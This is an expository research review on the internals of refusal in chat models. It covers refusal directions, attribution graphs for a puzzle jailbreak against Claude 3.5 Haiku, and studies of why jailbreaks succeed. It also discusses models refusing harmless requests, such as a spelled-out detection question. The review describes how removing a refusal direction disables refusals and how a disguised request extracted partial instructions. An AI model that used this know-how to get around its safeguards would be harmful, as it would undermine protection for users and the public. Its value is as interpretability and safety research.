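If many refusals share their last steps, it may be possible to control them all at one point. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had found such a point in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They had hoped to find a refusal circuit. In their post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they say that activation patching and similar methods roughly outlined one, but they "struggled" to learn much about refusal from it and turned to directions instead.

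To find a refusal direction, they ran a model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones. They recorded the activation $x(p)$ for each prompt $p$ at the same layer and position, averaged the activations in each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one would give the direction (4, 0). The second number is zero because its average is the same in both sets. We would expect this of anything unrelated to harm, if the two sets are otherwise alike.

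Removing this direction from the models' activations mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction is therefore a cause of refusals in these models, not just a correlate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, notes that the original demonstration was in English.

The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, which may include more than refusal. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of the models' abilities, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a direction found by a more selective method lowered the score only to 51.4. This suggests that the original direction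 also carried information the model uses for something other than refusing.

### Several directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether refusal depends on a single direction. They defined a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it should make a refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They searched for directions with these effects in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, instead of calculating one from averages.

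They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone consists of every mixture of a few basic directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in which no direction has a negative weight:

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

If two basic directions are at right angles, for example, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights can't be negative because subtracting one of the directions would work against refusal. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and measured the effect of removing each one.

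In every model, they found cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions stopped helping after four. Many directions therefore control refusal, but the cones that contain them have few dimensions compared with the thousands in these models' activations.

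A cone with five perpendicular directions doesn't necessarily contain five mechanisms. Removing one direction from an activation leaves the strength of a perpendicular direction unchanged at that point, but later layers compute from what remains, so the removal can still affect the other direction there. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the one calculated from averages, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

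They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other equally prominent in the activations at every layer they check. They measured prominence with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Several refusal directions came close to this standard, but each additional one had less effect than the last.

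When the researchers removed several of these directions from Gemma 2 2B together, the effect on refusals grew with each additional direction. With four or more, it exceeded the effect of removing the original direction alone. Removing several directions calculated from averages at different layers brought no such improvement. This is better evidence of multiple mechanisms than the shape of the cone, because if the directions all reflected one mechanism, removing more of them should have had little extra effect.

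A search for directions that can control a model may still find some that the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by constructing text that weakened one of the independent directions, which shows that a prompt can affect it. But they optimised the text for that purpose, so the result doesn't show whether this direction has any role when a model refuses an ordinary request. They also trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the original direction, so they may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

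The causal result from 2024 still holds. A single direction can switch most refusals on or off in the models tested. The later work challenges the claim that it is the only such direction, so a direction that passes the intervention test doesn't necessarily explain refusal completely.

### Do different refusals have different directions?

Models refuse for many reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, but those for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. This fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the "can't answer" features behind the Batson reply were separate from the "harmful request" features behind the bleach refusal.

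However, steering with any of the 11 directions gave the researchers much the same trade-off between refusing the right requests and refusing harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders offered a possible explanation. The categories shared a core set of refusal features, and each also had its own features that influenced the style of the reply. A direction calculated from vague requests can therefore differ from the others and still act mainly through the shared core. Removing directions also left other refusal components in place, which is consistent with the finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that there is more than one route to refusal.

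The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes a similar problem. It reports two nearly perpendicular directions for two categories of harm, with the caveat that the work can't show that the directions have different underlying causes. The work also hadn't yet separated a model's representation of harm from its refusal, so the two directions might represent two kinds of harm that lead to the same kind of refusal.

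### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Nobody can tell which of the two a direction represents if the model refuses every harmful request in the set of prompts and answers every harmless one. The researchers therefore examined cases where the models mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

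The researchers looked at activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the few fixed tokens that a chat program adds to mark the end of the user's turn. By both positions, the model has processed the whole request, but the models seemed to form much of their refusal at the added tokens. Without these tokens, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2.

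At each position and layer, they calculated the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$, and for harmless requests that it answered, $\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}$. They then scored each mistaken case, with activation $h$, by which average it resembled more:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

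For example, a prompt with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.2, meaning it is closer to the refused harmful requests than to the accepted harmless ones. A negative score would mean the reverse.

At the end of the request, the mistaken cases mostly grouped by harmfulness. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests, and harmful requests that it answered resembled other harmful ones. At the end of the added tokens, the cases grouped instead by whether the model refused. This grouping appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2.

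These scores show a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a steering experiment. They calculated a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the end of the added tokens. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse it. To tell the two apart, they followed a harmless request, such as one about how to "kill" the lights in a room, with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which a model would normally answer "No".

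Adding the harmfulness direction tended to make the models answer yes to the question, with a word such as "Certainly". A direction that only promoted refusals should have made "No" more likely, so this is good evidence that the direction affects how the models assess harm. The models still answered "No" when the refusal direction was added. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the refusal direction doesn't change the assessment. But "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the direction might have changed the assessment and promoted "No" strongly enough to hide the change.

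Two other findings support the separation. Training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. Harmfulness directions also differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for many specific dangers feed into a smaller set of general ones.

The bleach experiments support the same conclusion, although they used different tools and a different model. Suppressing the "harmful request" features removed the immediate refusal, but the reply was still about the danger of mixing the products. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to refuse in at least three separable steps: it represents a danger, treats the request as harmful, and begins an apology. The harmfulness direction could correspond to the first step, the second, or a mixture of both.

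### When the request is harmless

The distinction matters most for refusals that seem unreasonable. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill the lights in a room. It may have mistaken the request for a harmful one, or it may have represented the request as harmless and refused anyway, and its apology could be identical in both cases.

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) proposes that current safety training makes models rely too heavily on risky-sounding words and neglect the consequences of answering. This could explain why "kill" leads to a refusal, but not whether the word makes the model treat the request as harmful or promotes a refusal directly.

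The results from Zhao and colleagues favour the second possibility, at least on average. They tested models on XSTest, a set of safe prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. When the models refused these prompts, their internal states at the end of the request were closer to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful ones. If a risky word had led the models to mistake the requests for harmful ones, we would expect the opposite.

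An average can't show whether a model misclassified one particular prompt as harmful. Some of the refused requests may have resembled harmful ones, and the models may have misclassified those. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero may not be the right dividing line, because the groups could overlap. A developer investigating the request about the lights would have to calculate that request's score and then steer the model against the harmfulness direction. If the model still refused, misclassification would be a less likely explanation.

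Sometimes a separate filter blocks a request or response, rather than the model refusing. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers, describes classifiers that monitor what users send and what the model writes. They block content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and occasionally block legitimate requests. An investigator should rule out a filter before looking for a refusal feature in the model.

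### What activates the refusal direction?

If removing the refusal direction would make a model answer requests about fraud, weapons and mixing cleaning products, then the direction can't by itself explain why the model refused any one of them. It is like the single bell in a fire alarm system with sensors in every room. Cutting the wire to the bell silences every alarm, which proves that the bell is part of how the system works but doesn't show which room is on fire.

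The reasons for a refusal can also differ in ways that matter outside the model. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) ask whether refusals reflect a model's safety policy or government political censorship. Either could produce the same polite apology through the same direction, so showing that removing the direction ends the refusal would not establish which was responsible.

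The direction doesn't satisfactorily explain the contrast between the bleach advertisement prompts. Suppose it were strong when the prompt mentioned both bleach and ammonia and weak when it mentioned bleach alone. That would be informative, because the model might have refused through another mechanism. But we would still need to explain why the direction was stronger for the pair.

In defence of the refusal direction, the new question is much easier to investigate than the old one. Researchers no longer have to ask what produced a whole reply. They can measure the direction's strength as a single number and ask what raised it. Because the vector at each position is a running total, that number splits exactly into contributions:

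$$x \cdot r = e \cdot r + \sum_c o_c \cdot r$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting vector, and $o_c$ is the output of an earlier attention or MLP component $c$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strength is 1.5 for the bleach advertisement and 6 for bleach and ammonia together. If one MLP contributes 0.5 in the first case and 4 in the second, it accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5-unit difference. Researchers would next examine that MLP's input and continue tracing back towards the words in the prompt. The sum shows where the difference enters, but they would need an intervention to show that the component's input caused it.

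This approach works best if one direction has nearly all the influence on refusal. If several independent directions can each cause a refusal, researchers have to track all of them, or they may miss the one that caused the refusal on this prompt.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, describe two studies from 2025 that looked for features upstream of refusal. In one, Lee and colleagues searched early layers for sparse autoencoder features that strengthen the refusal direction in later layers. Steering with these features made the model refuse on three hand-picked prompts. The features can therefore lead to a refusal, but three hand-picked prompts give little idea of how often the method works.

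Yeo and colleagues first kept the features most similar to the refusal direction. From these, they selected the ones that most affected the output when patched between a harmful request that the model refused and one that it answered. Steering with the selected features could cause or prevent refusals.

The first filter may exclude the features most useful for explaining a particular refusal. In the bleach graph, the danger features influence the apology by activating the "harmful request" features, so they needn't resemble the refusal direction. A method that starts by selecting features similar to that direction could find the ones closest to the apology and miss the ones that represent the mixture of products.

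Kumar and Ahuja raise two further objections to both studies. The methods rank all the features at once and ignore how they interact. If either of two features is enough to cause a refusal, changing one alone may have no effect, and ranking them separately may rule out both. The methods also average a feature's estimated effect over all the tokens in the prompt. This makes it hard to tell which words matter and forces researchers to intervene on every token.

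Averaging over tokens would be a serious problem in the bleach case, because it would hide where the danger features become active. Attention only carries information forwards, so a model reading "bleach and ammonia" can't represent the mixture before it reaches "ammonia". If the danger features were already active at "bleach", they would be responding to something other than the combination, and the explanation of why the model accepts one product but refuses two would be wrong. Reversing the order of the products would be a second check, since the features should then become active only at "bleach".

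## A disguised request that was answered and a similar one that was refused

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write the bleach advertisement because it recognized, before it began its reply, that two ordinary products were dangerous together. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a jailbreak in which the model made a similar connection too late. The prompt hid a dangerous word in a puzzle and asked how to make the thing the word named. The model solved the puzzle, wrote one sentence of instructions and then refused to continue. When the researchers made the same request in plain words, it refused immediately.

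A month later, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a second prompt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). It made the same request with the dangerous word spelled out, and the model refused. They had chosen it as a comparison for the puzzle and expected it to fall somewhere between the puzzle and the plain request. Its attribution graph suggested that the model was refusing for a different reason, so they also tried harmless questions about how to detect the same thing:

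| How the word appears | Asked how to make it | Asked how to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| In plain text | Refuses | Answers |
| Hidden in a puzzle | Answers for one sentence, then refuses | Answers |
| Spelled out | Refuses | Refuses |

We need to explain why the model partly answered a harmful request when a puzzle hid the word, and why it refused a harmless question that spelled the word out.

### Writing a word without representing its meaning

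The model began its reply to the puzzle with the dangerous word. The graph for that word suggests that the model wrote it without first representing the topic. Separate groups of features picked out separate letters, and each group made outputs containing its letter more likely. None of these groups fed into a feature for the word's meaning. Their effects combined only in the output probabilities, where they made the dangerous word the most likely output.

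Surprisingly, one group of letter features did not promote the word. Lindsey and colleagues think this explains why the model had about a 10% chance of garbling the end of the word, since a model that represented a common word before writing it down should rarely misspell it.

The graph therefore suggests that the model had not yet formed a representation of the request's topic when it wrote the word, so the "harmful request" features had nothing to respond to.

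### The topic and the request stay apart

Once the model had written the word hidden in the puzzle, features for the word's meaning became active, but the model still didn't refuse. The graphs for the next few words show mostly copying and simple grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal.

The graphs omit inactive features, so the researchers looked outside them for features related to harmful requests or refusals. They found two plausible candidates. Both were active at the written word, but at only about 30% and 10% of the highest levels they reached on the plain request.

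Comparing the two prompts suggested why the model refused the plain request but answered the puzzle. In the plain request, features for the word combined with the verb to activate features for making the thing, which led to the "harmful request" features. In the puzzle, the model had features for the topic and for a request for instructions, but its attention heads apparently failed to combine them. The "making" features became active only when the model's reply restated the request.

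To test this, the researchers activated one of the "making" features at the written word. This activated the "harmful request" features, and the model could refuse immediately. The researchers then tried features that respond to the word more generally, at a range of strengths. These never made an immediate refusal the most likely reply and raised its probability from almost nothing to 6% at most, although they sometimes made the model refuse before the next sentence.

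This comparison is good evidence that the particular concept matters. Both interventions were at the same word and concerned the same topic, so a stronger representation of the topic doesn't seem to be enough. However, the researchers set the "making" feature to ten times the level it reached later in the reply, so its normal level might not have been enough.

When the model restated the request in its reply, the "making" features reached a more normal level, roughly 80% of their level on the plain request, but the model had only about a 5% chance of refusing at that point. The missing concept therefore can't be the whole explanation. It seems to matter whether the concept becomes active before or after the model has started to comply.

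The model also refused with high probability at this stage when the researchers replaced one word of the puzzle without changing its solution. The explanation gives no reason to expect this. It accounts better for the difference between the puzzle and the plain request than for the difference between two nearly identical puzzles.

### Why the refusal came at a new sentence

After restating the request, the model had two competing tendencies, to refuse and to finish the sentence it had started. For a few words it could still switch to refusing, and at one position about 30% of continuations did. Lindsey and colleagues checked the plausible alternatives at each position and found that after the next word, the model was very likely to continue until the clause or sentence ended. Grammar and consistency with what it had already written seemed to keep it answering.

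The refusal began in the next sentence, with the word "However". In the graph for that word, the "harmful request" features combine with "new sentence" features, which respond to punctuation such as full stops. Another group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I", the usual first word of a direct refusal. The graph therefore contains two competing ways of refusing.

The researchers tested the role of the sentence boundary by setting the "new sentence" features to zero. When they held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let the patterns change, it continued to comply.

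The second result is closer to how the model normally runs, because the attention patterns can respond to the change. It supports the idea that a new sentence makes a refusal possible, and it led to a prompt change that made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. But it also shows that the important part of this mechanism works through attention. A graph that holds attention patterns fixed would suggest that the "new sentence" features affect only how the refusal is worded, when they also affect whether the model refuses.

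### The same word, spelled out

When the word was spelled out, the model did combine the letters. In the graph for the first word of the refusal, "I", letter features lead to features for the dangerous word, which lead to "harmful request" features and then to "I". This is much like the refusal of the plain request, except that Chen and Lindsey found no features specifically for making the dangerous thing. The verb weakly influenced one early "harmful request" feature, but most of the influence came directly from the dangerous word.

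This seems to conflict with the explanation of the first case, which was that features for the word weren't enough to cause a refusal without the "making" features. In the second case, the model refused without those features.

Chen and Lindsey first considered a feature for the word that promoted several "harmful request" features. But this feature was more active on the plain question about detection, which the model answered, so it couldn't by itself explain the refusal. When they ignored this feature and traced back from the early "harmful request" features, they found mostly error nodes.

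The graph still suggested that replacing the verb for making with one for detecting would not change the reply, because the verb seemed to have so little influence. When the researchers tried this, the model still refused. Its first sentence was almost the same as before and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create the thing. A shorter detection question with the same spelling also got a refusal. Anyone who could use the chatbot could have run these checks, because they did not require access to activations.

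Someone who had seen only the model's earlier replies would probably have expected it to answer when the word was spelled out, because it had answered the detection question in plain text and when the puzzle hid the word. The prediction from the graph was therefore better than a natural guess made without looking at the model's internals, although it was one prediction about one unusual prompt. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in its updates like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

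The prediction could easily have failed. Error nodes may carry information about the verb, and the verb may affect where the model attends, so a weak arrow from the verb doesn't prove that the verb hardly matters. The direct connection from the word to the "harmful request" features could also have been a false shortcut that hid a step through the idea of making the thing. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* warns about this kind of shortcut. The refusal of the detection question makes a false shortcut less likely here.

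Chen and Lindsey also drew a graph for the word "creating" in the mistaken refusal. It suggests that the model combined the topic with a tendency to name something it would refuse to help with. Once it had started refusing, the model filled in a plausible activity to refuse, much as it had earlier continued an answer because it had started one.

They tested this by suppressing two groups of features at minus ten times their normal strength. When they suppressed the group that promotes writing the dangerous word, activity in the group that promotes writing "making" fell to 1% of its original level, and the model named an unrelated activity that it does refuse to help with. When they suppressed the refusal group, activity in the "making" group disappeared, and the model correctly named the activity the user had asked about. These results match the graph, although the interventions were very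 strong. They explain the refusal's wording better than the model's decision to refuse.

The cause of the refusal remains unknown. Chen and Lindsey suggest that the spelling may resemble jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training. If so, a feature for obscured text might be expected to feed the "harmful request" features, but they saw no direct evidence of one. They conclude that their method led them to the discovery but, mostly because of the error nodes, failed to explain why the model refused.

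### Tracing why a model attends to a word

Both cases depend on attention, especially the first, where the topic and the request stayed separate. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a way to trace attention.

An attention head gives each earlier position a score, then converts these scores into shares of its attention with the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. The score depends on the activation vector $x_q$ at the position that receives information and the vector $x_k$ at the position that might supply it. In the standard design, it is

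$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W x_k$$

where $W$ is a grid of numbers fixed by the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to rewrite both vectors as sums of features. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, (d_i^\top W d_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions. A large positive term means this pair of features increases the head's attention to that position, and a negative term means the pair reduces it.

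Kamath and colleagues also measure how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph. With transcoders, this is difficult because the number of chains of heads that can carry information between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. So they place autoencoder features at every layer, which means each arrow crosses only one layer of attention. The drawback is that the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an arrow may describe only what happens on the prompt being studied.

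One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph shows only that the model answered "B" because it had attended to the "B" in the list of options. The new method shows that certain heads respond to "correct answer" features, which are active on the option containing 1945. When the researchers suppressed these features on that option and added them to another, the model's answer changed.

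Another example is a yes-or-no question about whether bananas are yellow. One set of heads responds when the colour fits the fruit, and another responds when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate strengths, which makes this result more convincing than those that required very strong steering. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

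A head's score for one position doesn't explain how much attention that position receives, because other positions compete for attention. For example, a position with a score of 4 gets about 88% of the attention if the only other position scores 2, but about 12% if the other position scores 6. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important competing positions. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes also hid part of where the "correct answer" features came from.

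Heads can also substitute for one another. In an example about completing a repeated name, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that those heads normally compensate for the intervention.

The pairs of features in the attention scores could help explain why heads didn't connect the topic with the request in the first jailbreak, since they can show which match was missing or which negative term prevented the connection. Kamath and colleagues say they would like to study a related problem, how models bind things together in a text. Their published examples are all harmless questions and do not include the puzzle.

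In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported in their joint overview that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open models. By April 2026, Neuronpedia had announced circuit tracing with attention in its public tools. But studies from that year, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, still treated attention patterns as given. The latter extends the graphs to models that process images.

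Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. Their method splits the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. They tested it in a simplified setting and then applied it to language models, where some parts represented categories of meaning and others linked items together. The linking parts might help explain a case like the puzzle, where the model failed to link a topic to a request.

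Researchers can also simplify attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that most attention connections had no effect. To cover 90% of the influence on a graph's arrows, the retrained model needed on average 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. But a graph of the retrained model doesn't necessarily explain an output from the original, so this method can't investigate a reply a user has already received.

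*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead replaces a model's attention with many simpler units. Together with transcoders, these units gave a clear graph of how a two-layer model continues a repeated pattern. That model was too limited to show much more interesting behaviour, and refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku involve many more layers and concepts.

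### Error nodes and inactive features

Tracing attention doesn't solve the second case, because the trace there ended in error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues write in their joint overview that in many cases these nodes are so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared the model's output probabilities on ten samples with those of the version used for the graph. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 means a perfect match, was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. A divergence of 47 roughly means that outputs the model favours get less than one part in 10²⁰ of their usual probability.

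Error nodes restore the match by design, so this result is more useful as a warning about how badly the features alone reproduce the model than as evidence that the graphs need error nodes to be faithful, which is how the paper treats it. The features could still be useful, because small errors in early layers can grow into a large mismatch as later layers process them.

Better transcoders should reduce the problem. Researchers measure progress by completeness, the fraction of influence in a graph that passes through features instead of error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder distribute its limited number of active features freely across layers. Over 100 prompts, this improved completeness by only 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a version that gives each layer a fixed number. A better average also may not help with a particular prompt, because if the error nodes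 lie on the one path that leads to a refusal, the cause remains hidden even when features carry most of the other influence.

Inactive features would remain a problem even if the transcoder reproduced the model perfectly. In the first case, the researchers wanted to know why the "making" features were inactive at the written word. They could investigate this only because they already knew from the plain request which features to look for.

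*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, shows how to trace an inactive feature. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and is active only if the total is above zero. An ordinary graph traces the feature's final strength, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. *DifFRACT* instead traces the total, which is still informative when negative.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could help with the puzzle. Suppose a "making" feature starts at −5, the dangerous word adds 3 and the request for instructions adds 4. In the plain request, the total is 2, so the feature is active. In the puzzle, the request's contribution doesn't reach the written word, so the total there is −2 and the feature is inactive. Tracing the total would show that the word added its usual 3 and the request added nothing.

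This wouldn't show why attention didn't carry the request's contribution. Researchers would still have to choose which of the transcoder's millions of inactive features to trace. A similar prompt that gets a different reply can narrow the choice, as the plain request did here. They would have little idea which ones to trace for a refusal with no such comparison.

### Labels that mislead

The second case depends on the claim that no feature specifically for making the thing was active. Readers who inspected the published graph could reasonably have disagreed, because the example texts for some of the features seemed to be specifically about making the thing.

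Anthropic explains that the public examples came from an open dataset that was too narrow, while the researchers had assigned their labels using a different, internal dataset. To show the problem, they wrote more varied prompts and measured one feature's activity as a percentage of its highest level in the public examples. Activity reached 89% on a plain request for instructions, 112% on a harmless request for a meme, and 115% on a username that merely contained the word's letters. The feature was therefore active on many uses of the word, not just those about making the thing.

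A "harmful request" feature was harder to judge because no short prompt activated it as strongly as the best public examples did. But several short prompts about other harmful things activated it about as strongly as a short request for instructions, so it also seems broader than its public examples suggest.

If the researchers had relied on the public examples, they might have concluded that the model refused because it had recognised a request to make the thing, and they would have had no reason to try the question about detection. The first case carries the same risk, because its explanation depends on the difference between features for the word and features for making the thing. The steering results give those labels some independent support, since the two kinds of feature had different effects on the reply.

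One remedy is to test labels on new prompts automatically. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model reads the original prompt and writes a few others with the same structure but different names or concepts. For the Dallas prompt, a feature that stays active for other Texan cities but not for Californian ones probably represents Texas. A forum post about the same work, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, says the evidence comes from short factual prompts in one small model and makes no claim about adversarial prompts. Jailbreaks are adversarial, and an automatically written set of ordinary prompts might leave out the strange spelling in the second case.

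Another remedy is to rely less on example texts. Paper Notes' *Circuit Insights* describes a method that infers part of a feature's meaning from the transcoder's weights and part from its connections on specific inputs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Adding these later connections to a label based on texts shows what the feature can affect as well as when it is active.

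### How often the graphs give an answer

The estimate that about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight is rough. Lindsey and colleagues say the rate is hard to quantify, and it depends on what they found satisfying. It also covers all kinds of prompts, so we can't infer the rate for jailbreaks or refusals from it. That rate could well be lower, because disguised requests are unlike most of the text that transcoders are trained on.

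The researchers published only the cases where their method worked, and they call these a biased sample. Even in these cases, they say, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained researcher can sometimes find the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has an overall picture within one or two hours, although testing that picture takes longer.

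It is also unclear whether the second case counts as a success. The graph led to a surprising discovery that ordinary prompts confirmed, but it didn't identify the cause of the refusal. A developer looking for unnecessary refusals might call it a success because it turned up a harmless question that the model wrongly refused, but an investigator who has to explain the original refusal would call it a failure.

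Even a satisfying graph explains the model's behavior on only one prompt, and may not apply to another. The two requests here were almost the same, but the "making" features that seemed necessary for a refusal in the first case were absent from the refusal in the second. In their joint overview, Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts to find what they have in common.

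## Explaining hundreds of jailbreaks one at a time

The two disguised requests differed only in how they hid a word, yet their graphs suggested different reasons for the model's behaviour. Developers can't investigate every jailbreak by hand, so many researchers look for one mechanism behind them all. A newer method automates the search for an explanation of each jailbreak, since different jailbreaks may work in different ways.

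### Do jailbreaks make requests look harmless?

One popular explanation is that a jailbreak makes the model represent a request as less harmful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* on four open chat models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They found a direction for harmfulness in the models' activations by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, the activations at the end of a successful jailbreak were clearly a weaker match for this direction than those at the end of the plain request.

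The size of this drop didn't predict how well a type of jailbreak worked. The two types that weakened the match most were not the most successful, and a type that worked 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B weakened it comparatively little. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They suggest that a model may sometimes recognise the harm and answer anyway, for example because its tendency to follow instructions is stronger. According to Kumar and Ahuja, earlier work by Zou and colleagues found that a model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues say that work covered only two types of jailbreak.

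The measurement may also have captured something other than harmfulness. Ball and colleagues took it at the marker that ends the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues later found, in other models, that activations there mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. A successful jailbreak prevents a refusal by definition, so we would expect a weaker match at that position however the jailbreak worked. Ball and colleagues knew of similar evidence and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over the whole request. They reached similar conclusions, but the match dropped less in every model except MPT 7B, where the original drop was already small.

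Their steering experiments give better evidence that jailbreaks have something in common. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the activations with the jailbreak and without it. They then reran 20 successful jailbreaks of each type while subtracting one type's vector. On average across the types, between 0% and 14% still worked, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working, and some of the jailbreaks it stopped produced broken replies instead of refusals. Adding a jailbreak vector to requests without a jailbreak made the models answer 27% to 93% of them, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

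A vector from one type of jailbreak worked even on types with completely different wording, which Ball and colleagues take as a sign of a shared mechanism. But the types could share only their final effect on refusal and produce it in completely different ways. Each vector runs from a state in which the model tends to refuse to one in which it tends to answer, so subtracting it would push the model back towards refusing however the jailbreak worked.

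### Do different jailbreaks work differently?

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and report a dataset of 10,800 attempts. That total may include the 300 unaltered requests, since 35 times 300 is 10,500. They tested these on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median method worked between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model.

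They then trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On new attempts by the same methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

To see whether this ability carried over to unfamiliar methods, the researchers took the ten most successful ones and trained the probes on nine at a time. Average accuracy on the method left out was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only for a Mistral model without safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes couldn't detect.

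A simpler explanation for the poor transfer is that the probes may have learned to recognise methods, which wouldn't help with a method missing from their training data. If one method works 90% of the time and another 10%, and a test contains equal numbers of each, knowing which method each prompt uses is enough to predict success with 90% accuracy. If the probes did learn this, we would learn little from the result about how any of the jailbreaks work.

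Their steering experiment suggests that the probes had learned more than how to recognise attack methods. The researchers used the probes to alter activations while the models processed 100 harmful requests that used no attack method, and could make the models answer more or fewer of them. A probe that only recognised attack methods would be unlikely to have this effect. Nonlinear probes worked best.

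The two studies may be compatible. Ball and colleagues showed that one change can block many kinds of jailbreak, and Kirch and colleagues showed that signs of success in some kinds don't reliably predict success in another. Both results would follow if different kinds of jailbreak began in different ways but ended in the same way. Neither study explains why a particular jailbreak succeeded.

### Searching for the smallest repair

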